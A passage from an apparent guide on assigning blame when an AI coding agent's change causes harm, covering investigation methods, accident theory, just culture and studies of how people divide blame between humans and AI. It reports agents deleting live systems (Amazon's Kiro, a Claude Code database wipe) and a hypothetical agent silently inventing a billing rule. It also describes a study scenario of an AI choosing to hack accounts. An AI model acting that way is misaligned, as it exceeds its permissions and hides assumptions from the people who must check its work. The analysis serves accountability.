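2. When the developer commits the change, it links the logs to that exact version, using a digest (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does).
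3. It signs the whole record, so that anyone can detect later alterations.
4. Before release, another program looks for the record and blocks the change if it is missing or doesn't pass the company's rules.

Kainan and Hershman describe this design but don't report on its use in practice. They say a signature shows that a particular signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the record is complete or true, and it doesn't stop someone from deleting it.

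In Kainan and Hershman's scheme, the record must name an owner, the person accountable for the change, but naming a human reviewer is optional. In their worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person. A change could therefore have a complete, valid record even if no second person looked at it. A company that adopts the scheme should require every record to name a reviewer other than the owner.

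Even then, Ben's name in a signed record would prove only that the system put it there. It couldn't show that he understood the change, because the agent's log can't record understanding. A log of Ben's own activity couldn't show this either, since he could have left the file open for two hours while he was at lunch.

Farrag and Saber mention the view that checking can't usefully be recorded, because a compulsory form shows compliance and not judgement. This is true of a box marked "I have reviewed this code", which Ben can tick without reading anything. It is less true of a record he could hardly produce without doing the work. For example, before running the new module, he could write down what a customer with two discounts should pay and why. If his answer is right, he probably understands that part of the billing rules, and if the module then gives a different total, he has found a defect.

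### A record for the billing change

Here is what the company could have written down for the original change, assuming that Ben used his 20 minutes on the lines that matter most:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Ana asked the agent to rewrite the billing module. Full prompt attached. It contains no rounding rule. |
| System and version | Name and version of the agent and its model, with a link to the session log |
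| Parts edited by hand | None |
| Checks run | Ben read the 60 lines that calculate amounts. |
| Checks not run | Nobody read the other 1,140 lines, compared old and new bills, or confirmed the rounding rule with finance. The agent reported passing tests, but Ben did not rerun them. |
| Approver | Ben, for the 60 lines in this version only. Carla, for releasing it without the other checks. |
| Time spent | Ana: 1 hour. Agent: 30 minutes. Ben: 20 minutes of the 2 hours he estimated. |

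Ana and Ben could complete this in about five minutes, and software could supply the version numbers and the log. The entry for checks not run is the most useful and the one people will most want to leave blank. Carla would have had to read it before signing, and she might then have decided that comparing a few old and new bills was worth the delay.

The record is useful only if it is accurate, so Carla shouldn't punish Ben for admitting what he didn't read. If she does, the next record will leave out any checks that were skipped. The company should also store the record with the code, so that it is still available after the audit log's 180 days have passed.

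## Investigating a defect after it is found

Suppose the first overcharged customer complains on the third of the month. Carla opens the record, sees that Ben approved the change, and wants to call him in. She should leave that conversation until last, when she will know what Ben could have seen. An investigation can go in this order:

1. Contain the harm.
2. Preserve the prompts, versions and logs.
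3. Build a timeline from the instruction to the complaint.
4. Ask, at each point on the timeline, what could have stopped the defect.
5. Judge people's conduct.

Carla shouldn't run the investigation herself, because she set the 20-minute limit. Say the company gives the job to Elena, who manages another team.

### From the complaint back to the instruction

The company can contain the harm before it knows who was at fault. That same afternoon, it can cancel the next billing run, restore the old module and promise refunds. But somebody should copy the faulty module first, because if Ana asks the agent to repair it straight away, the agent may overwrite the version Elena needs to examine.

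Elena then saves Ana's full prompt, the session log, the test output, the agent's settings and the messages between Carla and Ben. She also needs the exact model version. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, warns that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt or configuration behind each result. Providers also update the models they host, so a test in the autumn may not reproduce what an agent did in the spring.

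To find out why the agent rounded up, Elena can run the same version of it 20 times with Ana's prompt and 20 times with the rounding rule added to that prompt. If the agent rounds up in 14 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the missing rule made a large difference. This is better than asking the agent for its reasons, because in a new session it would have no memory of the old one and would be guessing from the code.

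Another agent can help collect the evidence. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent at Amazon that diagnosed a night-time fault in under 14 minutes and left the decision to the engineer on duty. Almost 97 percent of its tool calls only read data. Elena should give her agent read-only access so that it can't alter the evidence.

Assume that the files confirm the record in the previous section. The timeline then looks like this:

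| When | What happened | What could have stopped the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Ana writes the prompt without a rounding rule. | A question to finance |
| 10:00 | The agent rounds every item up, doesn't mention that this is a guess, and reports passing tests. | A question to Ana, or a test with a known total |
| 10:30 | Ben asks for two hours. Carla gives him 20 minutes. | More time, or a smaller change |
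| 10:50 | Ben approves the change after reading the 60 lines that calculate amounts. | Running one old bill through the new code |
| 11:00 | Carla releases the module to every customer at once. | A trial with 80 customers |
| The 1st | The bills go out and nobody looks at them. | Comparing a few totals with last month's |

The agent was at fault for inventing a rounding rule without telling anyone, and Ana was at fault for leaving the rule out. Ben read the right lines, but he had no rule to compare them with and didn't run a bill. Carla cut the check to a sixth of the time it needed and then released the code without a trial.

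The provider's part is harder to establish from inside the company. Elena can find out whether the provider warns in its documentation that the agent fills gaps in its instructions, and whether a setting makes the agent list its assumptions. If there is no such setting, the provider's design is open to criticism, because the line "assumed: round up" would have let Ben find the fault in seconds. If the setting exists and Ana's company switched it off, the criticism applies to the company instead.

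### Looking past the last mistake

Ben was the last to examine the code, so he is the easiest person to blame. In *Human error*, the psychologist Reason (2000) calls blaming the individual the "person approach". Investigators who take this approach attribute accidents to carelessness or inattention, and respond with discipline, retraining and new procedures. Reason prefers a "system approach", in which investigators expect people to make errors and look for why the defences failed.

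Reason compares those defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from active failures, which are unsafe acts by the people doing the work. Others come from latent conditions, such as time pressure or understaffing. Designers and managers create these conditions, which can go unnoticed for years. Ben's approval was an active failure at most. Carla's limit was a latent condition, and the company could have found it before anything went wrong.

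The layers aren't independent, though the picture can make them look that way. The missing rounding rule weakened three of them at once, because the agent couldn't test for a rule it didn't have, Ben couldn't check for it, and Carla didn't know it was missing.

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wants investigators to go beyond assigning blame and study every factor, including social and organisational ones. She treats an accident as a failure of control. A system stays safe as long as something enforces its constraints, such as "no customer pays more than the contract says".

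Course slides from MIT list what a controller needs: a goal, the ability to change the system, a model of how it works, and a way to observe its state. Ben had the goal and could reject the change. But his model of the billing system lacked the rounding rule, and he could observe the code but not the bills it produced. Telling him to be more careful would fix neither problem. Carla, who was also a controller, one level up, could observe only the word "approved".

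Psych Safety's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, a summary of Leveson's paper, adds that investigators choose where to stop tracing causes, usually at a convenient place. If Elena stops at Ben, the company retrains Ben. If she goes one step further, she reaches Carla, then whoever told Carla to release the module that day. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, teaching notes on Leveson's method of investigation, calls the belief in a single root cause a seduction that leads companies to fix symptoms and have the same accident again. Elena might reasonably trace the causes back to the earliest decision that somebody at the company can still change.

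Leveson's theory also has a weakness, because an investigator can describe almost any accident afterwards as a failure of control, and the description doesn't show which missing control mattered most. Elena's experiment with the two prompts gives better evidence of which one did. The choice of theory also affects the findings, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out, so Elena should state which theory she used.

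Some of Ben's difficulty comes from the job itself. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied industrial plants where computers did the work and people watched them. Designers thought operators were unreliable, so they automated what they could and left operators the rest. The company installs the computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it does the job properly. Bainbridge calls this task impossible when the computer makes decisions faster and uses more information than a person can follow, because the operator can then judge only whether a decision looks acceptable.

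Bainbridge also cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade. A reviewer who used to write billing code can draw on that experience for a few years, but the next reviewer may never have written any. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise.

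Bainbridge was writing about checks in real time, which Ben doesn't have to make. Ben could have done his task with two hours and ten bills. Carla's limit put him under the time pressure that makes Bainbridge's operators fail.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Unlike the people in her timeline, Elena knows how it ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about 34 percent, while those who had been told that the British won put it at about 57 percent. In a second experiment he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still rated the outcome they had been told as more likely than people who hadn't been told.

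The rounding line seems like the obvious place to look to Elena because of hindsight bias. Ben saw 60 lines, any of which might have been wrong, and the rounding line was as neat as the others.

Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people judge a decision by its result. In a 1988 study, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to perform a bypass. The operation would relieve the patient's pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of such patients died from it. Students rated the decision as worse if they read that the patient had died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Students who were asked whether outcomes should count said they shouldn't.

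Carla may have given Ben 20 minutes for each of 30 earlier changes, all of which worked, and her superiors may have praised her for speed. The limit was just as risky then. If Elena criticises it only after a defect is found, she should also criticise whoever praised Carla.

Good intentions won't protect Elena from either bias, but she can arrange the work so that they have less effect:

- She writes down what each person knew at each time, using messages and logs from that morning, before she interviews anyone about what they should have done.
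- She looks at ten other approvals from the same month, including ones where nothing went wrong.
- She asks someone who doesn't know about the overcharge to assess the decisions.

These precautions also make it harder to settle for "human error" as the explanation. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter on how investigators judge the people in an accident, reports that over 70 percent of critical incidents in large, complex systems are typically attributed to human error. That figure depends on where investigators stopped looking as well as on what people did.

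### Slips, risky habits and recklessness

Elena can now judge conduct. Reason argues that an organisation needs a just culture, a shared understanding of which acts deserve blame and which don't. Without it, people won't trust the organisation enough to report mistakes. He cites work on aircraft maintenance by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, in which about 90 percent of quality lapses were blameless.

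Marx distinguishes three kinds of conduct. A slip is an unintended error, such as clicking "approve" on the wrong change. A risky habit (Marx's "at-risk behaviour") is a shortcut that a person takes because they believe the danger is justified or no longer notice it, such as approving any change that passes its tests. Recklessness is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustified risk. Marx would console the first person, coach the second and discipline the third. The size of the loss doesn't change the category, so a reckless approval that harmed nobody still deserves discipline.

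If Ana simply forgot the rounding rule, that was a slip. If she never gives agents the rules for calculations, that is a risky habit, and she needs coaching and a template. Carla's time limit looks like a risky habit too, since it had worked before. It would be reckless if she knew that another 20-minute review had let an overcharge through last month. Ben asked for more time, read the most important lines and recorded what he hadn't checked. He could have run one bill, but failing to think of it under that pressure is closer to a slip than to anything worse.

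Investigators can use the substitution test in cases like Ben's. They consider whether another person with the same skills and knowledge, in the same position, might well have done the same thing. If so, blaming Ben is unfair, and replacing him won't help. The aviation researcher Neil Johnston devised the test, and James Reason made it widely known.

Most people run the test in their heads, where hindsight can distort the result, but Elena can try it with real reviewers. She gives three people from another team the change, the agent's summary and the same 20 minutes that Ben had, without telling them that the change is faulty. If all three approve it, Ben's approval was ordinary, but if all three run a bill and find the fault, he has to explain why he missed it. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but their results are better evidence than Elena's guess about what they would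 do.

The test is flawed when the whole company has a bad habit. If every reviewer approves unread code, each can truthfully say that the others would have done the same. Passing the test then shows that Ben was not unusually careless, but the company still has to change the practice. Professional standards also matter, because competent people elsewhere may find one team's normal habit plainly unacceptable.

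Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot who writes about safety, doubts that investigators can simply find the line between slips and recklessness. Someone has to draw it, and he thinks the important question is who does. If Carla draws it, her limit will probably look like a reasonable business decision and Ben's approval like a risky habit. The categories can still be useful, but Dekker's point is a strong reason to have someone with no part in the case make the decision, with help from Ben's fellow reviewers.

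### Do blameless reviews excuse negligence?

Software companies apply similar ideas in the "blameless postmortem", which the people involved write after an outage. It describes what happened, what they saw and assumed at the time, and what the company will change. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and Google's engineers later published guidance on it. The reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. A review can still record that Ben approved the change at 10:50, as long as it doesn't accuse him.

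Critics object that this assumption is sometimes false. In the version where Ben had two days but went home after 20 minutes, he did not act sensibly. A review that assumes he did will recommend better tests and leave careful reviewers wondering why they make the effort. Customers may also feel cheated if a company investigates itself and announces that nobody was to blame.

Defenders can answer that blaming people discourages reporting, a harm that is easy to miss because nobody sees the reports that aren't made. If Carla punishes Ben, the next reviewer who notices a rounding fault after release may fix it without reporting it. Reason (1997) suggests that responses such as "blame and train" persist partly because they relieve anxiety. Managers are seen to act, whether or not this makes another accident less likely.

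The evidence mostly supports the view that people report more errors when they don't fear punishment. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that let air traffic controllers report incidents in confidence without being punished. Reports to the national air traffic service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Amy Edmondson expected better nursing teams to have fewer recorded drug errors, but her 1996 study of eight hospital units found that teams with more supportive managers had more recorded errors. The most likely explanation is that their nurses were more willing to talk about errors.

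Both results show that a count of reported errors is a poor measure of safety, since it can rise because people have become more honest. If Carla sees reported defects double after the first blameless review, she shouldn't conclude that the reviewers have become careless. Neither result shows, however, that accidents became rarer.

The Danish law also addresses part of the objection, because its protection did not cover gross negligence. A company can likewise announce in advance that reviews are blameless unless there is evidence of recklessness or deceit, in which case someone else will investigate separately. That investigator should gather their own evidence, because if they can use what Ben told Elena in confidence, he and his colleagues will tell her less next time. Under this arrangement, Ben could speak freely if he had 20 minutes, but could still face discipline if he went home early.

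### Amazon's dispute over its coding agent

In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed in one region of mainland China. Sources told the Financial Times that the outage lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon publicly blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

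The two accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Amazon didn't deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources didn't deny that the permissions were too broad. Both could be causes, since the permissions allowed the deletion but didn't by themselves bring it about. Amazon's comparison with other tools shows that such permissions are dangerous whoever holds them, but not that an engineer working by hand would have deleted a live service.

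It is also unclear who the "user" was, because the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the access controls. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that nobody had to review the change. At least one safeguard was therefore missing, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

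Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders were also tracking how many people used AI tools, with a goal of 80 percent using them every week. That could be a latent condition, though nobody has shown that it influenced this engineer. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use.

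Four questions would settle most of the dispute:

| Question | Operator at fault | Tool at fault | Organisation at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the engineer ask for? | To rebuild the live service | A small repair | A standard procedure that was wrong |
| Did Kiro ask before deleting? | Yes, clearly, and the engineer agreed | No, or its request was vague | Managers had switched the request off |
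| Where did the extra permissions come from? | The engineer added them against policy | Kiro's installation added them unasked | Another team granted them and nobody checked |
| Could Kiro tell that the service was live? | No, the engineer had labelled it a test copy | Yes | No, nothing in the system marked it as live |

The answers could show that more than one party was at fault. Amazon should have most of the answers in its logs. It also reviews incidents through a process it calls Correction of Error, and publishing its review of this incident would support its position more than repeating "user error". Until it does, the public evidence supports Amazon's claim about the access controls but not its claim that the cause was "not AI". The evidence also doesn't show that Kiro malfunctioned, because Kiro may have been told to rebuild the service, in which case it did what it was asked.

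Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, so it is convenient for an unnamed user to take the blame instead of the tool. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge what they saw. Its report of a second outage also needed qualifying. Amazon called the claim "entirely false" as applied to its cloud division, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

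"User error" is a more convincing explanation when one person controlled everything. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Claude Code change his website's systems. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as safe to delete, and it erased a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. He had chosen the task, the permissions and the level of review, so he was both operator and organisation. Even so, the deletion might have been prevented if the tool had asked him to confirm whether this was the live site.

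In March 2026 Amazon had another dispute, this time about failures of its shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

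By Amazon's own account, the bad advice came from the AI tool. The tool relied on an outdated wiki, the engineer believed the advice, and nothing limited the damage. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should. To judge the engineer fairly, an investigator would need to know whether the tool showed which page its advice came from and how old that page was.

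## How people divide blame between humans and AI

Ben's managers, his colleagues or, if a customer sues, a jury may read Elena's report and form their own view of him. The accidents Elish studied suggest that such people blame the operator too readily, but a few famous cases can't show how common this is. In an experiment, researchers can give hundreds of people the same story and change one detail, such as whether Ben worked with an agent or a person.

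### A human partner or an AI partner

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. In the first, half the participants imagined approving bank loans with a colleague, and the other half with an AI system. An audit then found that their team had discriminated against applicants, but did not say which team member had caused it. Participants rated their own share of the responsibility from 0 (none) to 100 (all). The later experiments changed the mistake or asked about another employee's responsibility instead.

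| Who was judged, and for what | Human's share with a human partner | Human's share with an AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discrimination (first experiment) | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Another employee, falsified client finances | 51.4 | About 65 |
| Another employee, wrong file numbers | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Oneself, loans that clients couldn't repay | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Another employee, discrimination | 55.1 | 64.1 |
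| Oneself, discrimination (fourth experiment) | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The human's share of the responsibility was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner, and the severity of the mistake made almost no difference. People held themselves less responsible than they held others, but having an AI partner raised their own share too. In the first experiment, they still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility.

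Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so they assume that the human had the real choice. In the second experiment, participants also rated how autonomous each partner was, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point rise in the human's share. The results did not support two other explanations. Participants with an AI partner didn't feel a greater threat to their self-worth, and ratings of how much of a mind the partner had did not predict responsibility.

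The evidence for autonomy is weaker than it looks, because participants rated the AI's autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Some may have called the AI less free to justify the answer they had already given. The researchers also did not preregister their plans, and all the stories were about bank loans. Accepting responsibility for an imaginary mistake is also easy, because it carries no penalty such as a lost bonus.

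These people may not have been biased. Nyilasy and colleagues think blame should be split evenly when the story doesn't say who erred. But if an AI system can't be responsible for anything, the right answer on a scale that runs only from the human to the AI is to give the human all the blame. That is still unfair, because the scale had no place for the manager who chose the system or the company that built it.

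### When a machine hands over to a person

Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* examines whom people blame when a machine passes control to a person shortly before something goes wrong. Thirty Americans read about 16 accidents in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The accidents differed in how long the driver had been in control, how hard the conditions were and how much recent practice the driver had. On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average rating was 12.5, and no accident averaged above 28.

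The results barely changed when Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4). Another 35 people gave similar answers whether the question was about fault, blame, cause or legal liability.

The driver was always the last to act in these stories, so people may have blamed whoever had control at the end. Avery's second experiment tested this explanation. Its 130 participants read about a judge who set bail at $40,000, rather than a more usual $5,000, after being advised that the defendant was high risk. The defendant, a Black man, couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Half of the participants read that the advice came from an AI system, and half that it came from a human expert with an equally good record.

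Participants gave the judge about 53 out of 100 points of blame when the other party was a human expert, and about 62 when it was the AI. Avery calls this tendency to over-blame the person who takes over from a machine "fumble bias". The nine-point difference is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found, so replacing a human partner with a machine seems to add roughly ten points to the remaining human's share of the blame. Much of the far larger imbalance against the drivers probably has other causes, such as the common belief that whoever is at the wheel is responsible.

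Avery's explanation is that people look for someone capable of acting morally. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63, the expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and assigned more fault to those with higher ratings. But this correlation combines ratings of humans and machines, so it may only reflect the AI's low scores on both measures. Nyilasy and colleagues found that ratings of the partner's mind, including the ability to tell right from wrong, didn't predict responsibility once they had accounted for the type of partner. This favours autonomy as the explanation.

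Other research on driving gives mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Awad and colleagues, which found that when a human and an automated driver shared a car and both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. It also cites Franklin and colleagues, who found more blame for automated drivers in the situations they tested.

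### When the AI chose the harmful step

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested autonomy more directly by varying how much the AI decided. In every version of their story, an AI system hacked bank accounts. In one, the user told it to make money by hacking. In another, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. In a third, the AI chose the goal as well. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated each party's blame separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

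| What the AI decided | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The method | 50 | 74 |
| The method and the goal | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado studied a scenario in which a person asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, then swapped the roles. People mainly blamed whoever had chosen to hack, but they gave the person 94 points of blame for that choice and the AI 74. So people are willing to blame an AI heavily, but they blame a human more for the same decision.

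Blame also depended on who else was in the story. When a developer had skipped the security tests, participants judged the user less harshly, but their view of the AI hardly changed. When the story described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the blame participants gave the user for asking only for money fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party separately, so they could raise one score without lowering another. The scores of 50 and 28 come from groups recruited for different experiments, with average ages of about 38 and 45, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

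### Where the AI's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues tested what people do when they blame an AI and then learn that it can't pay or stand trial. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, taught them what counts as legal fault, and gave each two of four cases. In one case, an AI system deleted business data from a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups. In another, an editor gave an author's manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it.

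The jurors first divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it (the provider). Of the 190 who passed a reading check on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Nguyen and colleagues then told all the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the points again among the other three.

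Three of the jurors began with the same allocation in the manuscript case: 10 points for the victim, 40 for the provider, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. They redistributed the AI's 15 points in three different ways:

| What the juror did | Victim | Provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the provider | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Raised everyone's share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
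| Moved blame towards the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 |

Whether the second juror shifted blame onto the victim and the user depends on the standard. If the provider should answer for everything its system does, then both the second and third jurors did, because the provider got less than 55. By this standard, blame shifted in 71 of the 97 allocations that had given the AI some fault, or 73 percent. If removing the AI should leave the other three in the same proportions as before, only the third juror shifted any blame. By that standard it happened in 26 of 95 allocations, or 27 percent. (The calculation leaves out two allocations that had given the AI all 100 points.)

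The first standard makes more sense when the system itself was faulty, since the provider built it, but it is too strict when the user ignored clear warnings. Neither percentage describes jurors in general, because most allocations gave the AI no blame. Blame shifted in about 18 or 7 percent of all 389 allocations that passed the check. Still, where courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the third juror's change would mean that a victim who lost $100,000 gets $75,000 instead of $90,000.

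Some of the shift in points may have come from jurors changing their minds. This can't be ruled out, because no comparison group divided the points twice with the AI still on the list. The jurors were online workers with university degrees, and unlike a real jury, they never discussed the case with one another.

In the last part of the experiment, the jurors saw how their percentages would translate into money. Some learned of rules under which a payment jumps once a share passes a threshold, but they crossed the threshold in only ten of 258 allocations (3.9 percent), compared with 2.3 percent among jurors who hadn't learned of such a rule. One juror who crossed it lowered the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for the victim to receive compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Others gave new reasons but didn't mention the money.

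### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Medical AI often only advises, and lawyers have worried that a doctor who follows unusual advice will be easier to sue. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this in a randomised trial. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

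The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, who could serve on a jury, and 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. It also included 1,358 German adults, to help separate the effect of nationality from that of being a doctor. It helps to arrange the average ratings by the dose the patient received:

| Dose the patient received | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
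|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | About 6.1 |
| Unusual, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated the doctor 0.42 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the doctor gave. German physicians clearly penalised going against the AI only when the doctor gave the unusual dose, and German adults only when the doctor gave the standard one. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting its advice as about equally reasonable. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) used the same story with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and the new American results match theirs.

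The differences are modest, and every average was above the midpoint of 4, so most participants probably found the doctor's decision defensible in every version. The researchers used a single story, collected the data in 2023 and 2024, and excluded nearly half of the 2,291 American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

People judge a human more harshly for rejecting an AI's finding when they know the AI was right. In an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). They saw the radiologist as more liable if an AI system had found the abnormality, according to Xi and Shroff's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

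AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, reports figures on radiologists' liability in its blog post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had found, 72.9 percent of participants held the radiologist liable, compared with 50 percent when the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were 78.7 and 63.5 percent. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the brain bleed figure fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent.

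Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a similar case. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75 percent blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed after looking at the scan once, when the AI had already flagged it, but only 53 percent did if the radiologist had looked twice. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second look also reduces blame when the AI missed the bleed.

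These results could push radiologists to agree with the AI even when it is wrong. A radiologist who correctly rejects 100 false alarms will never have to defend those decisions in court, but may have to defend the one mistaken rejection, and hindsight bias makes that mistake look more obvious than it was.

### Why the results differ

Some of these findings seem to conflict. People blamed the driver and the judge more than the AI, but blamed the hacking AI more than its user. No single experiment explains all of this, but four differences between the stories probably account for much of it.

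The driver, the judge and the radiologist all acted last, but in the hacking story the AI did. The order of actions can't fully explain how people divided blame, because they blamed the user who ordered the hacking more than the AI that carried it out.

Blame also depends on whether the AI advised or acted. The judge could have set a different bail, but nobody had a chance to stop the AI from hacking. The agent in the billing case wrote the code itself, but none of it ran until Ben approved it, so people are likely to see Ben much as they saw the judge. If the company had let the agent release its own changes, people would probably blame the agent more.

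People judge a human more harshly for overriding the AI, especially if the AI turns out to have been right. Ben's agent gave no warning about rounding and reported that the tests had passed, so he didn't override anything. If it had flagged the rounding line and he had approved the change anyway, he could expect people to judge him much more harshly.

Finally, participants can blame only the parties a study offers them, and the loan experiments offered two. Carro and Lagnado's participants judged the user less harshly when the story included a developer, but Avery's participants gave drivers nearly all the fault even when they could blame the company instead. One likely reason for the difference is that Carro and Lagnado said exactly what the developer had done wrong, while the company in Avery's study had only created the AI.

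### Corrections for someone judging a case

Researchers have directly tested two corrections. Bernstein's team told people how often the AI is wrong. Avery told some participants about research showing that handovers put the person taking over at a disadvantage. In Avery's experiment, which had 80 participants, the judge's share of the fault fell from about 62 points to 51. But those participants were told plainly that handovers set people up for failure, so some may have just given the answer they thought was expected. An even split isn't always fair either, since a reviewer who had two days and went home early deserves more than half the blame.

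The other steps below follow from the experiments, but nobody has tested them as corrections. Elena, or anyone else who has to judge Ben, could work in this order:

1. Name every person and organisation that could have prevented the defect, and write down what each of them did or failed to do. "The provider" is too vague to compete with "Ben approved it". Don't split one party into several, because a longer list can make everyone else look less guilty.
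2. Find out how much time the reviewer had, what the agent reported, and how often its reports and warnings are wrong.
3. Rate each party's conduct separately before dividing 100 points among them.
4. Imagine that a human colleague had done the agent's part. If Ben's share falls, there should be a reason for the difference, such as that he could have trusted a colleague's word about the tests.
5. If the agent received any points, ask what they were for, and give them to whoever could have prevented that particular failure.

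The last step can change the result considerably. Suppose one of Ben's colleagues gives him 50 points, the agent 30, and Ana and Carla 10 each. If the colleague then removes the agent and raises the other shares in proportion, Ana and Carla end up with 14 points each and Ben with 71, a gain of 21 points that isn't based on any new information about him.

Elena would ask why the agent got 30 points. If it was for inventing a rounding rule without saying so, Ana could have prevented that by supplying the rule, and the provider could have prevented it by making the agent list its assumptions. Splitting the agent's points equally between Ana and the provider gives Ben 50, Ana 25, the provider 15 and Carla 10. Elena should then question Carla's 10 points, since the colleague may not have known that Ben asked for two hours and got 20 minutes.

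## Who answers in law and before professional bodies

Elena's points measure blame, but they don't determine who pays the customers. To decide that, a court needs a legal rule that connects the injured person to the payer, and different rules apply to different payers.

| Possible payer | Rule | What the other side must show |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Professional duty | The person broke the profession's rules, even if nobody lost money |
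| Individual | Negligence | The person owed them care, didn't take it, and caused a foreseeable loss |
| Employer or deployer | Contract | It didn't deliver what it promised |
| Employer | Liability for staff | An employee was at fault while doing their job |
| Provider | Product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm, however careful the maker was |
| Provider | Contract | It broke its own terms, which often limit what it owes |

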